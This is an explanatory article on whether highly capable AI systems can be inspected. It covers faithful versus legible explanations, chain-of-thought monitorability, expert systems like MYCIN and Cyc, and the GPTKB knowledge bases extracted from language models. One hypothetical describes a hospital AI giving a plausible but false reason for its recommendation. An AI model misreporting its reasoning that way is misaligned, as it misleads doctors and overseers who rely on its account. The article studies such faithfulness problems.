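# Can people inspect what a highly capable AI knows, and can it explain itself?

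## What it means to inspect what an AI knows

Inspecting an artificial intelligence (AI) system means examining the information it contains, how it reaches its conclusions and the actions it proposes. When programmers wrote every rule and fact a program used, anyone with access could read them in its files. The strongest current systems acquire most of their knowledge by training on text and other data, and they store it in a form that nobody wrote or labelled. They hold more knowledge than a person could read in a lifetime, and on hard problems they can reason at a length that few people have time to follow.

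One proposed way to inspect what an AI knows is to have it explain itself. A self-explanation is any account of a system's knowledge, reasoning or plans that comes from the system itself, or from a model trained to produce such accounts from the system's internal states. People disagree about whether these accounts make it possible to inspect a highly capable system, partly because they use the words "inspect" and "explain" differently.

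### Language models, parameters and activations

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it picks a probable continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and they determine how the network behaves. Training, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them in small steps so that the network gives a higher probability to the words that come next in the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this first stage as weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want.

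Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a particular input. Suppose a neuron, which is a single unit of the network, multiplies two incoming numbers by its parameters, 0.5 and −0.3, and adds the results. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, its activation is 0.7. If they are 4 and 1, its activation is 1.7, though its parameters are the same. A large language model has many neurons arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the input to the next.

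A system's knowledge store is everything it can draw on to answer or act, in whatever form, which includes more than its parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers for definitions, proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the arrangement of the network), while a system adds other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. If a system can search the web or consult a database, those sources are part of its knowledge store too.

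A knowledge base stores knowledge as separate, explicitly written statements. Many use triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vienna, capital of, Austria". A person can find, correct or delete that triple. If a search finds no triple about Vienna, the knowledge base has none.

A learned knowledge store has no separate entry for each fact. A language model completes "The capital of Austria is" with "Vienna" because training set its parameters to values that make that word probable. Many parameters contribute to that result, and they also contribute to other outputs. Asking the model is an imperfect way to find out what it knows, because its answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the knowledge store. A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing, since the model may answer correctly when the question is worded differently.

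### Lookup, tracing and plan review

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. The doctor deciding whether to prescribe it can inspect the system in three ways.

Lookup means finding what the system holds on a topic. The doctor might check amoxicillin, a more common choice, and find that the system correctly lists it as a penicillin. Lookup can also happen before any patient arrives, and it can expose problems that a single case would not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld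 the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Looking up "asthma" would have revealed the association, but recognizing the danger required medical knowledge from outside the model.

Tracing means following how the system reached a conclusion. For the doxycycline recommendation, a trace might run from the recorded allergy to the exclusion of amoxicillin, and from there to the next suitable drug. In a knowledge base that includes rules, tracing is a mechanical procedure. The section *Knowledge-Level Explanation* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes a "how" command that displays the rule behind an answer. The user can repeat the command for each condition of the rule, down to the statements that someone entered directly. A "whynot" command helps the user find out why the system failed to reach a conclusion. The book's motivating example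 is a system that advises doctors, who are legally responsible for the treatment and cannot simply trust its answer.

Tracing a neural network is much harder, because the literal trace is a record of arithmetic. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image network, performs about ten billion operations to classify one image. Any trace that a person can use must therefore be a summary, and a summary can be wrong. The paper also distinguishes explanations of what information a network contains, which correspond to lookup, from explanations of why a particular input leads to a particular output, which correspond to tracing.

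Plan review means judging what the system proposes to do before it does it. Here the plan might be five days of doxycycline, a check on the third day, and hospital admission if the patient's breathing gets worse. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient is pregnant, which the record omits. Doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, so the doctor rejects the plan without seeing the system's parameters or any account of its reasoning. Even a flawless trace of that reasoning would not show an error, since every step follows from the record. But plan review depends on what the reviewer can foresee, and the doctor will approve a harmful plan if they don't know enough to recognize the harm.

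### Faithful, legible and complete

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. It is legible if its intended reader can follow it in the time available, so a page that a specialist can follow in an afternoon may be illegible to a doctor with five minutes. It is complete if someone could recover the system's whole behaviour from it.

An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the hospital's system is a neural network, and it chose doxycycline because the patient's ward nearly always used that drug in the training records. But the system writes that the reason was the penicillin allergy. The doctor can follow this explanation in seconds, so it is legible, but it is false and doesn't show how the system would treat other patients.

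Now suppose the hospital prints every activation the network computed for this patient. The printout is faithful, because those numbers did lead to the recommendation. But no doctor could follow it, and nobody could use it to predict what the system would recommend for the next patient. Imagine instead a table that lists the system's recommendation for every possible patient record. The table is complete, because anyone who had it could reproduce all of the system's behaviour. But it would be too long to read, and it would not show what caused any entry, since a list of rules or a panel of doctors could have produced an identical table.

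Researchers use these words in somewhat different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people). In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use "completely faithful" for roughly what "complete" means here. They require the explanation to be a text from which a fixed program can compute the probabilities of the system's outputs to any desired precision.

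A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, can be legible without being faithful, and the difference is easy to overlook. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined a solution to a competition geometry problem in which the model twice stopped to consider that it might have made a mistake, once about the problem setup and once about the coordinates of a point. The researchers had the model finish the solution many times from different places and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The remark about the setup made no difference, but the one about the coordinates led the model to a sign error and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Both remarks are clear English, and a reader could not tell from the words which one mattered. Other language models, asked to pick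 out the influential steps, beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Most of the analysis concerns small models solving mathematics problems, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Legible written reasoning can also leave out what the reader needs. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored chains of thought on legibility and on "coverage", whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. When they deleted steps from good chains, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible. Coverage is narrower than completeness, which concerns everything the system might do rather than a single answer.

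Of the three properties, faithfulness is the hardest to establish. Researchers can test legibility on readers, and completeness by trying to predict what the system will do. To test faithfulness directly, they would have to compare the explanation with the network's internal process, which, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet fully interpret as reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use indirect tests instead. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

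### The arithmetic of reading

GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers extracted from a language model, contains about 100 million short statements. Reading them all at three seconds each would take about nine and a half years without a break, or more than 28 years at eight hours a day. Checking a statement usually takes longer than three seconds.

A thousand people working eight hours a day could read the same statements in under two weeks. But each would read no more than a thousandth of them, so nobody would notice a contradiction between two statements that went to different readers. There are about five quadrillion pairs to compare. Software can search for some kinds of contradiction if the statements use a consistent vocabulary.

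The parameters themselves are worse. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, amounts to 56 billion bits. They set this against ordinary reading of English nonfiction, at 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word. With seven bits to a character, a reader who never stopped would take in

238 × 4.6 × 7 × 525,600 ≈ 4 billion bits a year,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The small model would take 14 years, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored in the same way, would take 2,000. Memory is no help either. The record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, which Suzuki and Wang convert to at most 233,000 bits. That is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the person who recited the digits did not have to understand them.

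A person also cannot follow a network's computation by hand. ResNet performs ten billion operations on one image, which would take more than 300 years at one operation a second.

Some long texts can be shortened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the company Anthropic used its model Claude to cut an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Reading nonstop at three seconds a line, a person would need about 20 months for the original and less than three days for the shorter version. But Suzuki and Wang prove that if a system, such as a capable AI model, performs well in a complex enough environment, no short explanation of it is complete.

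### Any part, or the whole

A person may be able to read any part of a system on request without being able to take in the whole. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can take in the entire model at once and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) uses the same terms and keeps decision trees (branching sequences of questions) simulatable by limiting their depth. Lipton observed that a sufficiently unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even if every rule is easy to understand.

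Recent work gives some support to the idea that people can read the individual parts of a neural network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. If it holds up, a researcher could pick almost any neuron and get a sensible description of it. However, the model's behaviour depends on how the neurons combine, and the arithmetic above still applies to such a long list of descriptions. Cammarata is optimistic about understanding these combinations too, and argues that researchers can study the connections between neurons directly.

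Two leading research teams no longer make a full account their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from a long-term programme of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate misbehaviour in models that people already use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind. These changes in priorities do not show that a full account is impossible.

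Much of the disagreement about inspecting advanced AI comes from this difference. People who think inspection is feasible often mean that any part of what the system knows can be examined, just as any book in a large library can be opened even though nobody has read them all. Doubters often want an assurance about everything the system knows, including the parts nobody has examined. The two groups can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it can be inspected.

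How much of the system somebody has to inspect depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know why it recommended doxycycline for one patient needs only the few relevant parts. Finding out whether it would recommend a fatal dose for any patient requires covering the whole system, either by reading it all or by using a method that doesn't need a human reader. Sampling works well for common faults. If 1% of 100 million statements are false, a reader who checks 1,000 at random should find about ten. But if only one statement is dangerous, a reader who checks a million, which takes about five weeks of nonstop reading, has a 1% chance of seeing it. Reading on request has a similar weakness, because somebody has to think of the request. A hospital with the pneumonia model would have had to think of asking about asthma.

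## Cyc and the expert systems: knowledge stored as readable statements

The hospital system imagined above would be easiest to inspect if people had written down everything it knew, one statement at a time. In expert systems, which researchers began building around 1970, people write down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program called an inference engine applies those rules to a case.

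### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, used a doctor's answers about a patient with an infection to work out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommend antibiotics. It reasoned backwards from its goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could name one, then treated each condition of those rules as a smaller goal and looked for rules that could establish it. When no rule could supply a fact it needed, it prompted the doctor for it.

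*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN recorded this search as a tree. Each goal's entry listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. The command WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal that prompted it, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to whatever supported it.

In a sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays rule 37. MYCIN had already established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. A second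 WHY brings up rule 3, which uses the family to identify the species. The doctor then types HOW to see how MYCIN reached the oxygen finding, and MYCIN cites rule 27. When the doctor asks about the staining result, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

All of MYCIN's rules were built from 60 basic components, each with a template for putting it into English, so MYCIN could translate any rule, including a newly added one. These explanations were faithful because they were translations of the rules MYCIN had applied.

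### Repairing a rule

A trace is most useful when the answer is wrong. Suppose the hospital's system contains three rules:

1. If a drug treats the patient's infection and no rule excludes it, recommend it.
2. If the patient is allergic to penicillin and the drug is a penicillin, exclude the drug.
3. If the drug's name ends in "-cillin", it is a penicillin.

For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, the system recommends co-amoxiclav. The doctor knows that co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, a penicillin, and asks how the system reached its answer. Rule 1 recommended the drug because it treats pneumonia and nothing excluded it. Rule 2 should have excluded it, but only the allergy condition was met, because the system had not established that the drug was a penicillin. Only rule 3 could have established that, and it failed because "co-amoxiclav" doesn't end in "-cillin".

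The doctor changes rule 3 so that it checks the names of a drug's active ingredients, and runs the case again. The system now finds amoxicillin among co-amoxiclav's ingredients, excludes the drug and goes on to doxycycline. This one edit fixes the error for future patients and for other combination drugs. But mecillinam is also a penicillin, and the new rule still misses it because its name ends in "-cillinam". The trace gave the doctor no reason to think of mecillinam, because it covered only what the system had used in this case.

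TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, guided experts through this kind of search. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a session from December 1975 in which an expert rejects one of the bacteria MYCIN named and lists two it missed. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the wrong answer. The expert accepts the rule but says it should not have applied, because it requires the organism's family to be unknown, and MYCIN should have been able to work out the family. TEIRESIAS then displays the rules that could have identified the family and marks the condition that blocked each one. The expert finds nothing wrong with these rules and decides that one is missing.

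The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS first mistranslates it, turning each line into two conditions, and the expert corrects the translation. The program also suggests adding a condition about where the organism entered the body, because most existing rules on the subject have one. When MYCIN runs the case again, it no longer lists the wrong bacterium and now includes both missing ones.

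Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, and chose that rule because it would display many of the program's features. The session shows that the procedure can work, but not how often it would find faults that nobody had planted. The procedure also depended on an expert who could recognize a wrong answer and on an inference engine without faults.

A rule can be readable and still make no sense to its reader. Davis reports that MYCIN's own experts were sometimes astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it, so TEIRESIAS required a written reason for each change. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in 1975 and writing an essay about why a simple rule on the antibiotic tetracycline was hard to understand. The rule barred the drug for young children without giving the reason, which is that tetracycline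 can permanently discolour developing teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe found the same gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics without mentioning that each strengthens the other's effect. A trace ends at statements that somebody entered, and a reader who doubts one of them has to look elsewhere for the justification.

### Cyc: common sense as assertions

Expert systems covered narrow subjects, and their builders could seldom reuse the rules. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021), a marketing document, blames the shortcuts builders took to finish each system. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat proposed to write down the general knowledge that all such systems lacked. According to Copeland's *CYC*, the project, called Cyc, began in 1984 with a budget of $50 million. Lenat (1995), in an article also titled *CYC*, gives examples of the knowledge entered, such as that you have to be awake to eat,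 and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Each statement in Cyc is an assertion in a logical language called CycL. CycL can express sentences that are awkward to write as triples, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and even more awkward ones about what one person believes about another's wishes. Every assertion belongs to one or more contexts, so Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and none in the real world. Cycorp explains that when an assertion comes from outside rather than from Cyc's own reasoning, the system records who or what entered it and when.

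*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) works through a small example of Cyc's reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Daughters are children and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter. Someone who sees an event knows who did what. A first step is a significant accomplishment, learning of such an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happiness makes you smile. The engine finds this argument mechanically by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption and can show the chain of combined statements to explain why it concluded that the person is smiling.

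Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, so the result is an argument rather than a proof. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and prefers the more specific ones. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he also lives in Vitoria, where Lenat and Marcus suppose most people speak Basque, Cyc favors Basque. Lenat's team at first attached numbers to assertions, much as MYCIN did, but stopped because dozens of people were inventing figures for hundreds of thousands of rules.

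By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on the project and entered roughly a million assertions by hand. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, counted more than 25 million in 2021 and put the cost at $250 million. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, so more staff would not necessarily have helped.

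Even someone who read all 30 million assertions would see only a small part of what Cyc can conclude. One assertion, that two biological groups share no members unless one contains the other, replaces about a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse". Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from the whole knowledge base could generate tens of billions of new conclusions.

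This makes lookup harder than in a plain list of facts, because a search may find no assertion on something Cyc could still work out. Asking Cyc is not conclusive either. It stops when the time allotted to a question runs out, and Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) warn that even simple queries can get lost among millions of seemingly relevant inferences. Lenat had accepted this in 1995. To gain speed and a richer language, he gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find everything that follows from its assertions.

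### Arguments hundreds of steps long

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds, and Cycorp mentions chains of hundreds or even thousands. Cyc records every step and the source of each fact and rule. Templates turn the steps into English that Lenat and Marcus call "somewhat stilted but readable".

If each step takes 15 words, a thousand-step argument takes about an hour to read. Cyc therefore shows the user a few key steps, and the user can expand any of them, then expand the steps inside those. The user can reach every step but will normally see few of them, and may miss an error in a step that looked too obvious to expand. Lenat and Marcus report no test of whether people notice a wrong step in such an explanation.

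Length also weakens an argument whose steps are only usually true. If each of a hundred steps held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time. Some chains can be checked partway through. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal explanations of statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain ran from a mutation to a nearby gene, to the protein it produces, to a reaction the protein could speed up, and after about ten more steps to early osteoporosis. Such chains often included intermediate predictions, such as slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which the researchers could check against patient records.

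When Cyc gave right answers too slowly, its builders showed its step-by-step reasoning to human experts who did the same task quickly, and asked how they avoided so much work. The builders often turned the answer into a new special-purpose reasoner. One balances chemical equations using a notation suited to the task. Another stores chains of location in advance, so that Cyc can confirm in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team switched off the general-purpose prover, meant as a last resort, after it had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries. Sharma and colleagues trained decision trees to choose the inference steps most likely to succeed, which cut reasoning time about tenfold on thousands of queries.

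Most of this work aimed at speed rather than readability, although a shortcut that an expert recognizes is probably also easier to follow. For correctness, the builders relied on a tool that warned them when a new assertion appeared to contradict an old one. Often both were true in different contexts, such as different years, so the builders recorded each one's context. The tool could not detect a false statement that contradicted no other statement. A later section discusses the separate problem of finding the error in a long argument.

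### The case for explicit reasoning, and the reply

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should be led to more and more basic knowledge and finally to the starting assumptions, with a source for each piece. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models cannot offer this because they are trained to produce plausible text, and cite a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a convincing one to an article that did not exist. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and the best ones no longer make some of the elementary mistakes the paper describes. But the argument about explanation still applies, because a language model writes new text when it justifies an answer, whereas Cyc displays the statements it used.

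They proposed combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing them. Cyc would check a model's claims and supply common sense for its training, while the model would help translate English into CycL. An early trial showed that the translation step can fail. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and in the resulting CycL the date touched the object. Even if every later step of reasoning were valid, the answer would address the wrong question, so an inspector has to check the translation as well as the reasoning trace.

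In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept the list but consider Cyc too complicated and too closed. They propose instead s(CASP), an open-source reasoning program with only a few mechanisms. Like MYCIN, it starts from a question and works backwards. Suppose its rules are that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal in this respect. Its proof that a sparrow flies is also its explanation, and a tool can translate that proof into English. If asked whether a penguin flies, s(CASP) fails to prove that it does, and explains the failure by proving that it does not. Related programs can learn such rules, including the exceptions, from small datasets.

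Its simplicity should make s(CASP) easier to audit than a system with 1,100 reasoners. Its applications include advice on chronic heart failure, legal reasoning, checks on aircraft systems and a chatbot that uses a language model to translate between English and logic, each of which covers a limited subject. Tudor and colleagues set out to organize what s(CASP) can do under the list's headings, but a program can satisfy every item on the list in some small example and still lack the knowledge that general competence requires.

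Critics of Cyc point to that missing knowledge. Copeland judged its treatment of causation and other old philosophical problems "disappointingly weak" and rejected Lenat's forecast of human-level breadth and depth of knowledge early in the twenty-first century. In 1995 Lenat expected the first million assertions to be enough for Cyc to gather further knowledge by reading and learning. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc still needed better language understanding, and they conceded that its knowledge was often not deep or broad enough. Liu concludes that the project failed. Its secrecy made it hard to judge from outside, but Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after four decades. Cycorp reports hundreds of deployments for companies and government agencies. These may well have been useful, but success at chosen tasks doesn't show general competence.

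The critics' evidence concerns how Cyc got its knowledge much more than whether people could inspect it. Writing the assertions by hand made each one readable, but it also limited their number to what a team of about 50 people could write. One way around that limit is to have a language model write the statements, which is how GPTKB was built. An older approach is to build a system that learns from experience and stores what it learns as explicit statements from the start.

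### Systems that learn in explicit statements

Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, gives a reason to expect that such systems are possible, and even unavoidable. The hypothesis is that a machine cannot learn new things in general, without a teacher, unless it generates explanations for itself. A good explanation refers to how the parts of a thing relate, especially what causes what. To learn something new, a machine has to reason from partial knowledge, so it must be able to examine what it already knows and how it learned it. If Thórisson is right, any sufficiently general learner will contain explicit causal knowledge that people could, in principle, inspect.

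Language models count against the hypothesis, since they have learned a great deal about many subjects and nobody designed them to represent causes explicitly. Thórisson might answer that they are not general learners in the intended sense, which involves learning continuously while pursuing goals, or that training has produced such representations inside them. The hypothesis also concerns explanations that a system uses internally. Thórisson sets aside explaining things to others, and a structure that helps a machine learn may not be legible to a person.

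In *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Reykjavik University, Rörbeck (2022) asked whether two existing systems, AERA and NARS, could explain themselves to people. Thórisson, who works on AERA, supervised the thesis, and Pei Wang, who created NARS, co-advised it. Under the thesis's four requirements, a system must handle causal knowledge, inspect and revise what it knows, estimate how confident it should be, and reason. Rörbeck analysed both systems through worked examples but did not run an experiment on how well they explain themselves.

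NARS stores statements such as "robin is a kind of bird" with two numbers, a frequency and a confidence. For "dogs are black", the frequency rises with every black dog observed and falls with every dog of another colour, while the confidence rises with every dog. In the thesis's main example, NARS receives five statements about robins, gulls and swans. Because robins resemble swans and swans swim, it would conclude that robins probably swim. Anyone can see how NARS reached that conclusion and what is wrong with it, and Rörbeck expects that further evidence about birds that don't swim would correct it. NARS can also record that one event follows another, but that alone does not establish that the first caused the second.

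AERA learns small models, each linking a pattern to what follows from it. It runs them forwards to predict and backwards to plan. In the thesis, it controls a simulated arm that holds a cube and has to move a sphere. The arm can move, grab and release. When AERA predicts that the hand will be empty, a separate display program traces the prediction to the release command and the model that connects the two. Plans can be traced too, from the goal for the sphere's position to a subgoal for the hand and then to a move command. The thesis also mentions a more ambitious demonstration, in which AERA learned to take part in a simulated television interview by watching two people, but does not analyse explanations of what it learned there.

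Rörbeck calls it "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if given that goal. At the time, the explanations came from the display program and the person reading it. They were not always easy to read, even with only one arm and two objects. AERA's statements refer to things by labels such as "v0", and the same label can stand for different objects in different statements. In the model for the grab command, Rörbeck says one such label is "presumably the hand".

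## GPTKB: writing out what a language model knows

GPTKB builds its knowledge base by prompting a language model for facts about one subject after another, whereas Cyc's builders wrote statements by hand. It stores the answers as triples that anyone can browse and search.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built the first version of GPTKB because ordinary tests of a model's knowledge contain only questions that somebody thought to ask (*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, 2024). They found, for example, that the model produced a lot of information about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing knowledge bases do not cover.

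### The crawl

GPTKB grows in rounds. The researchers choose one starting subject and prompt the model to return all the facts it can about that subject as subject-predicate-object triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very well-known subjects and five or ten for obscure ones, because without this guidance the model returned similar numbers for every subject. If the model has no knowledge of the subject, it should return an empty list. The model then sorts the objects of the triples into named entities, such as people and places, and everything else, such as dates. Each new entity becomes a subject in the next round.

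Hu and colleagues started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 described a system of linked documents. The first round produced triples such as these:

- Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT
- Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett, MA

It also gave the number of Bush's children, which was wrong by one. MIT and Everett are named entities, so they join the queue, while the number of children does not. In the second round, the model receives the same prompt about MIT and then about Everett. Suppose it returns:

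- MIT, location, Cambridge, MA
- MIT, founded, 1861
- MIT, notable faculty member, Vannevar Bush
- Everett, MA, located in, Massachusetts

The crawl then adds Cambridge and Massachusetts to the queue of entities to ask the model about. It skips the year, which isn't a named entity, and Bush, whom it has already covered. The real crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

The answers contain many duplicates, since the model may write "instanceOf" for one subject and "isA" for another. After the crawl, a program merged rarer relation names into more common ones with similar meanings, which reduced the number of names from 788,000 to 567,000. The program also merged two entries for people if they had the same birth date, similar names and enough identical triples. It did not merge other kinds of entity, so the river Elbe has at least five entries. Three give its length as 1,094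 km and two as 1,091 km.

### Three large runs

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method and used GPT-5.1 to write the triples for GPTKB 2.0. For each knowledge base, another AI system checked about 1,000 sampled triples against the web.

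| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% |

Even the most expensive run cost less than two hundredths of a cent per triple. By Liu's figures, Cyc cost almost $7 per assertion.

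The accuracy figures are hard to compare. In the first run, 61% of the triples were "plausible", meaning that the search results fitted the statement without confirming it. For GPTKB 2.0, the checker also saw a description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that withholding these descriptions lowered the share judged true to 80% and raised the share judged false to 7.7%. Much of the apparent improvement over v1.5 may therefore come from giving the checker more information. People who checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 with the descriptions judged 94.5% true and 2% false.

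Earlier versions of GPTKB identified an entity by its name alone, so they mixed up the city of Munich with the 2005 film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a unique number, a short description and a list of other names. When GPT-5.1 writes that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. It shows their descriptions to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which can choose one, reject them all or answer that it is unsure. If the only existing Munich is the capital of Bavaria, the smaller model should reject it, and the program then creates an entry for the film. Later prompts about the film include its description so GPT-5.1 doesn't return facts about the city.

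A version that relied on names alone listed 365 entities as members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the true number is 21. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the program had matched a new name to an existing entity, and 91 were correct.

Readers can inspect these decisions on the project's website. The page for New York City lists "The Big Apple" among its other names, and clicking on that name brings up the triple in which it appeared, the candidates and the prompt. Readers can also follow the path from Vannevar Bush to any entry. These records show how the researchers' program built the knowledge base, but not why GPT-5.1 produced a particular fact. The triples also have no sources, whereas Cyc recorded who or what had entered an assertion.

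In November 2026, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski released a tool, described in *GPTKB Studio*, that lets anyone run a crawl on a chosen topic, with a choice of models and languages. Their largest example covers Germany, starting from Berlin. It took 6.3 days with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, and produced 223,237 triples about 29,423 entities. In their tests on several topics, 78% of a sample of 61 merges were correct, so anyone who builds a knowledge base this way should check the merges too.

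### Counting statements

Database queries can count and compare the 100 million triples, so people can learn from them without reading them all. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compares such counts with ChatGPT's answers about itself. ChatGPT gave no useful answer when asked how many individual people it knew, while GPTKB v1.5 has entries for about 1.2 million. ChatGPT also answered that it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the knowledge base has more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

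Counts can also show when a model's knowledge ends. GPTKB v1.5 lists 232 deaths in 2024 but very few from June onwards, which fits the June 1 cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-4.1's training data.

But counting statements can give a misleading picture of what they describe. GPTKB v1.5 labels 196,000 entities female and 168,000 male, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 knows more women than men. Only about 22% of the entries for people include gender, though. The first GPTKB also had more female labels than male ones, even though its first names suggested more men. The models may include gender more often when the person is a woman, in which case GPT-4.1 could know more men than women despite the labels.

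### Invented facts

Some entries describe things that do not exist. The first GPTKB contains fictional characters with made-up codes, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". More often, the subject is real and the fact is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not verify. In 32, the object was incorrect. For example, one triple names William McKinley, a president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. The other 18 had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects, or relations that made no sense.

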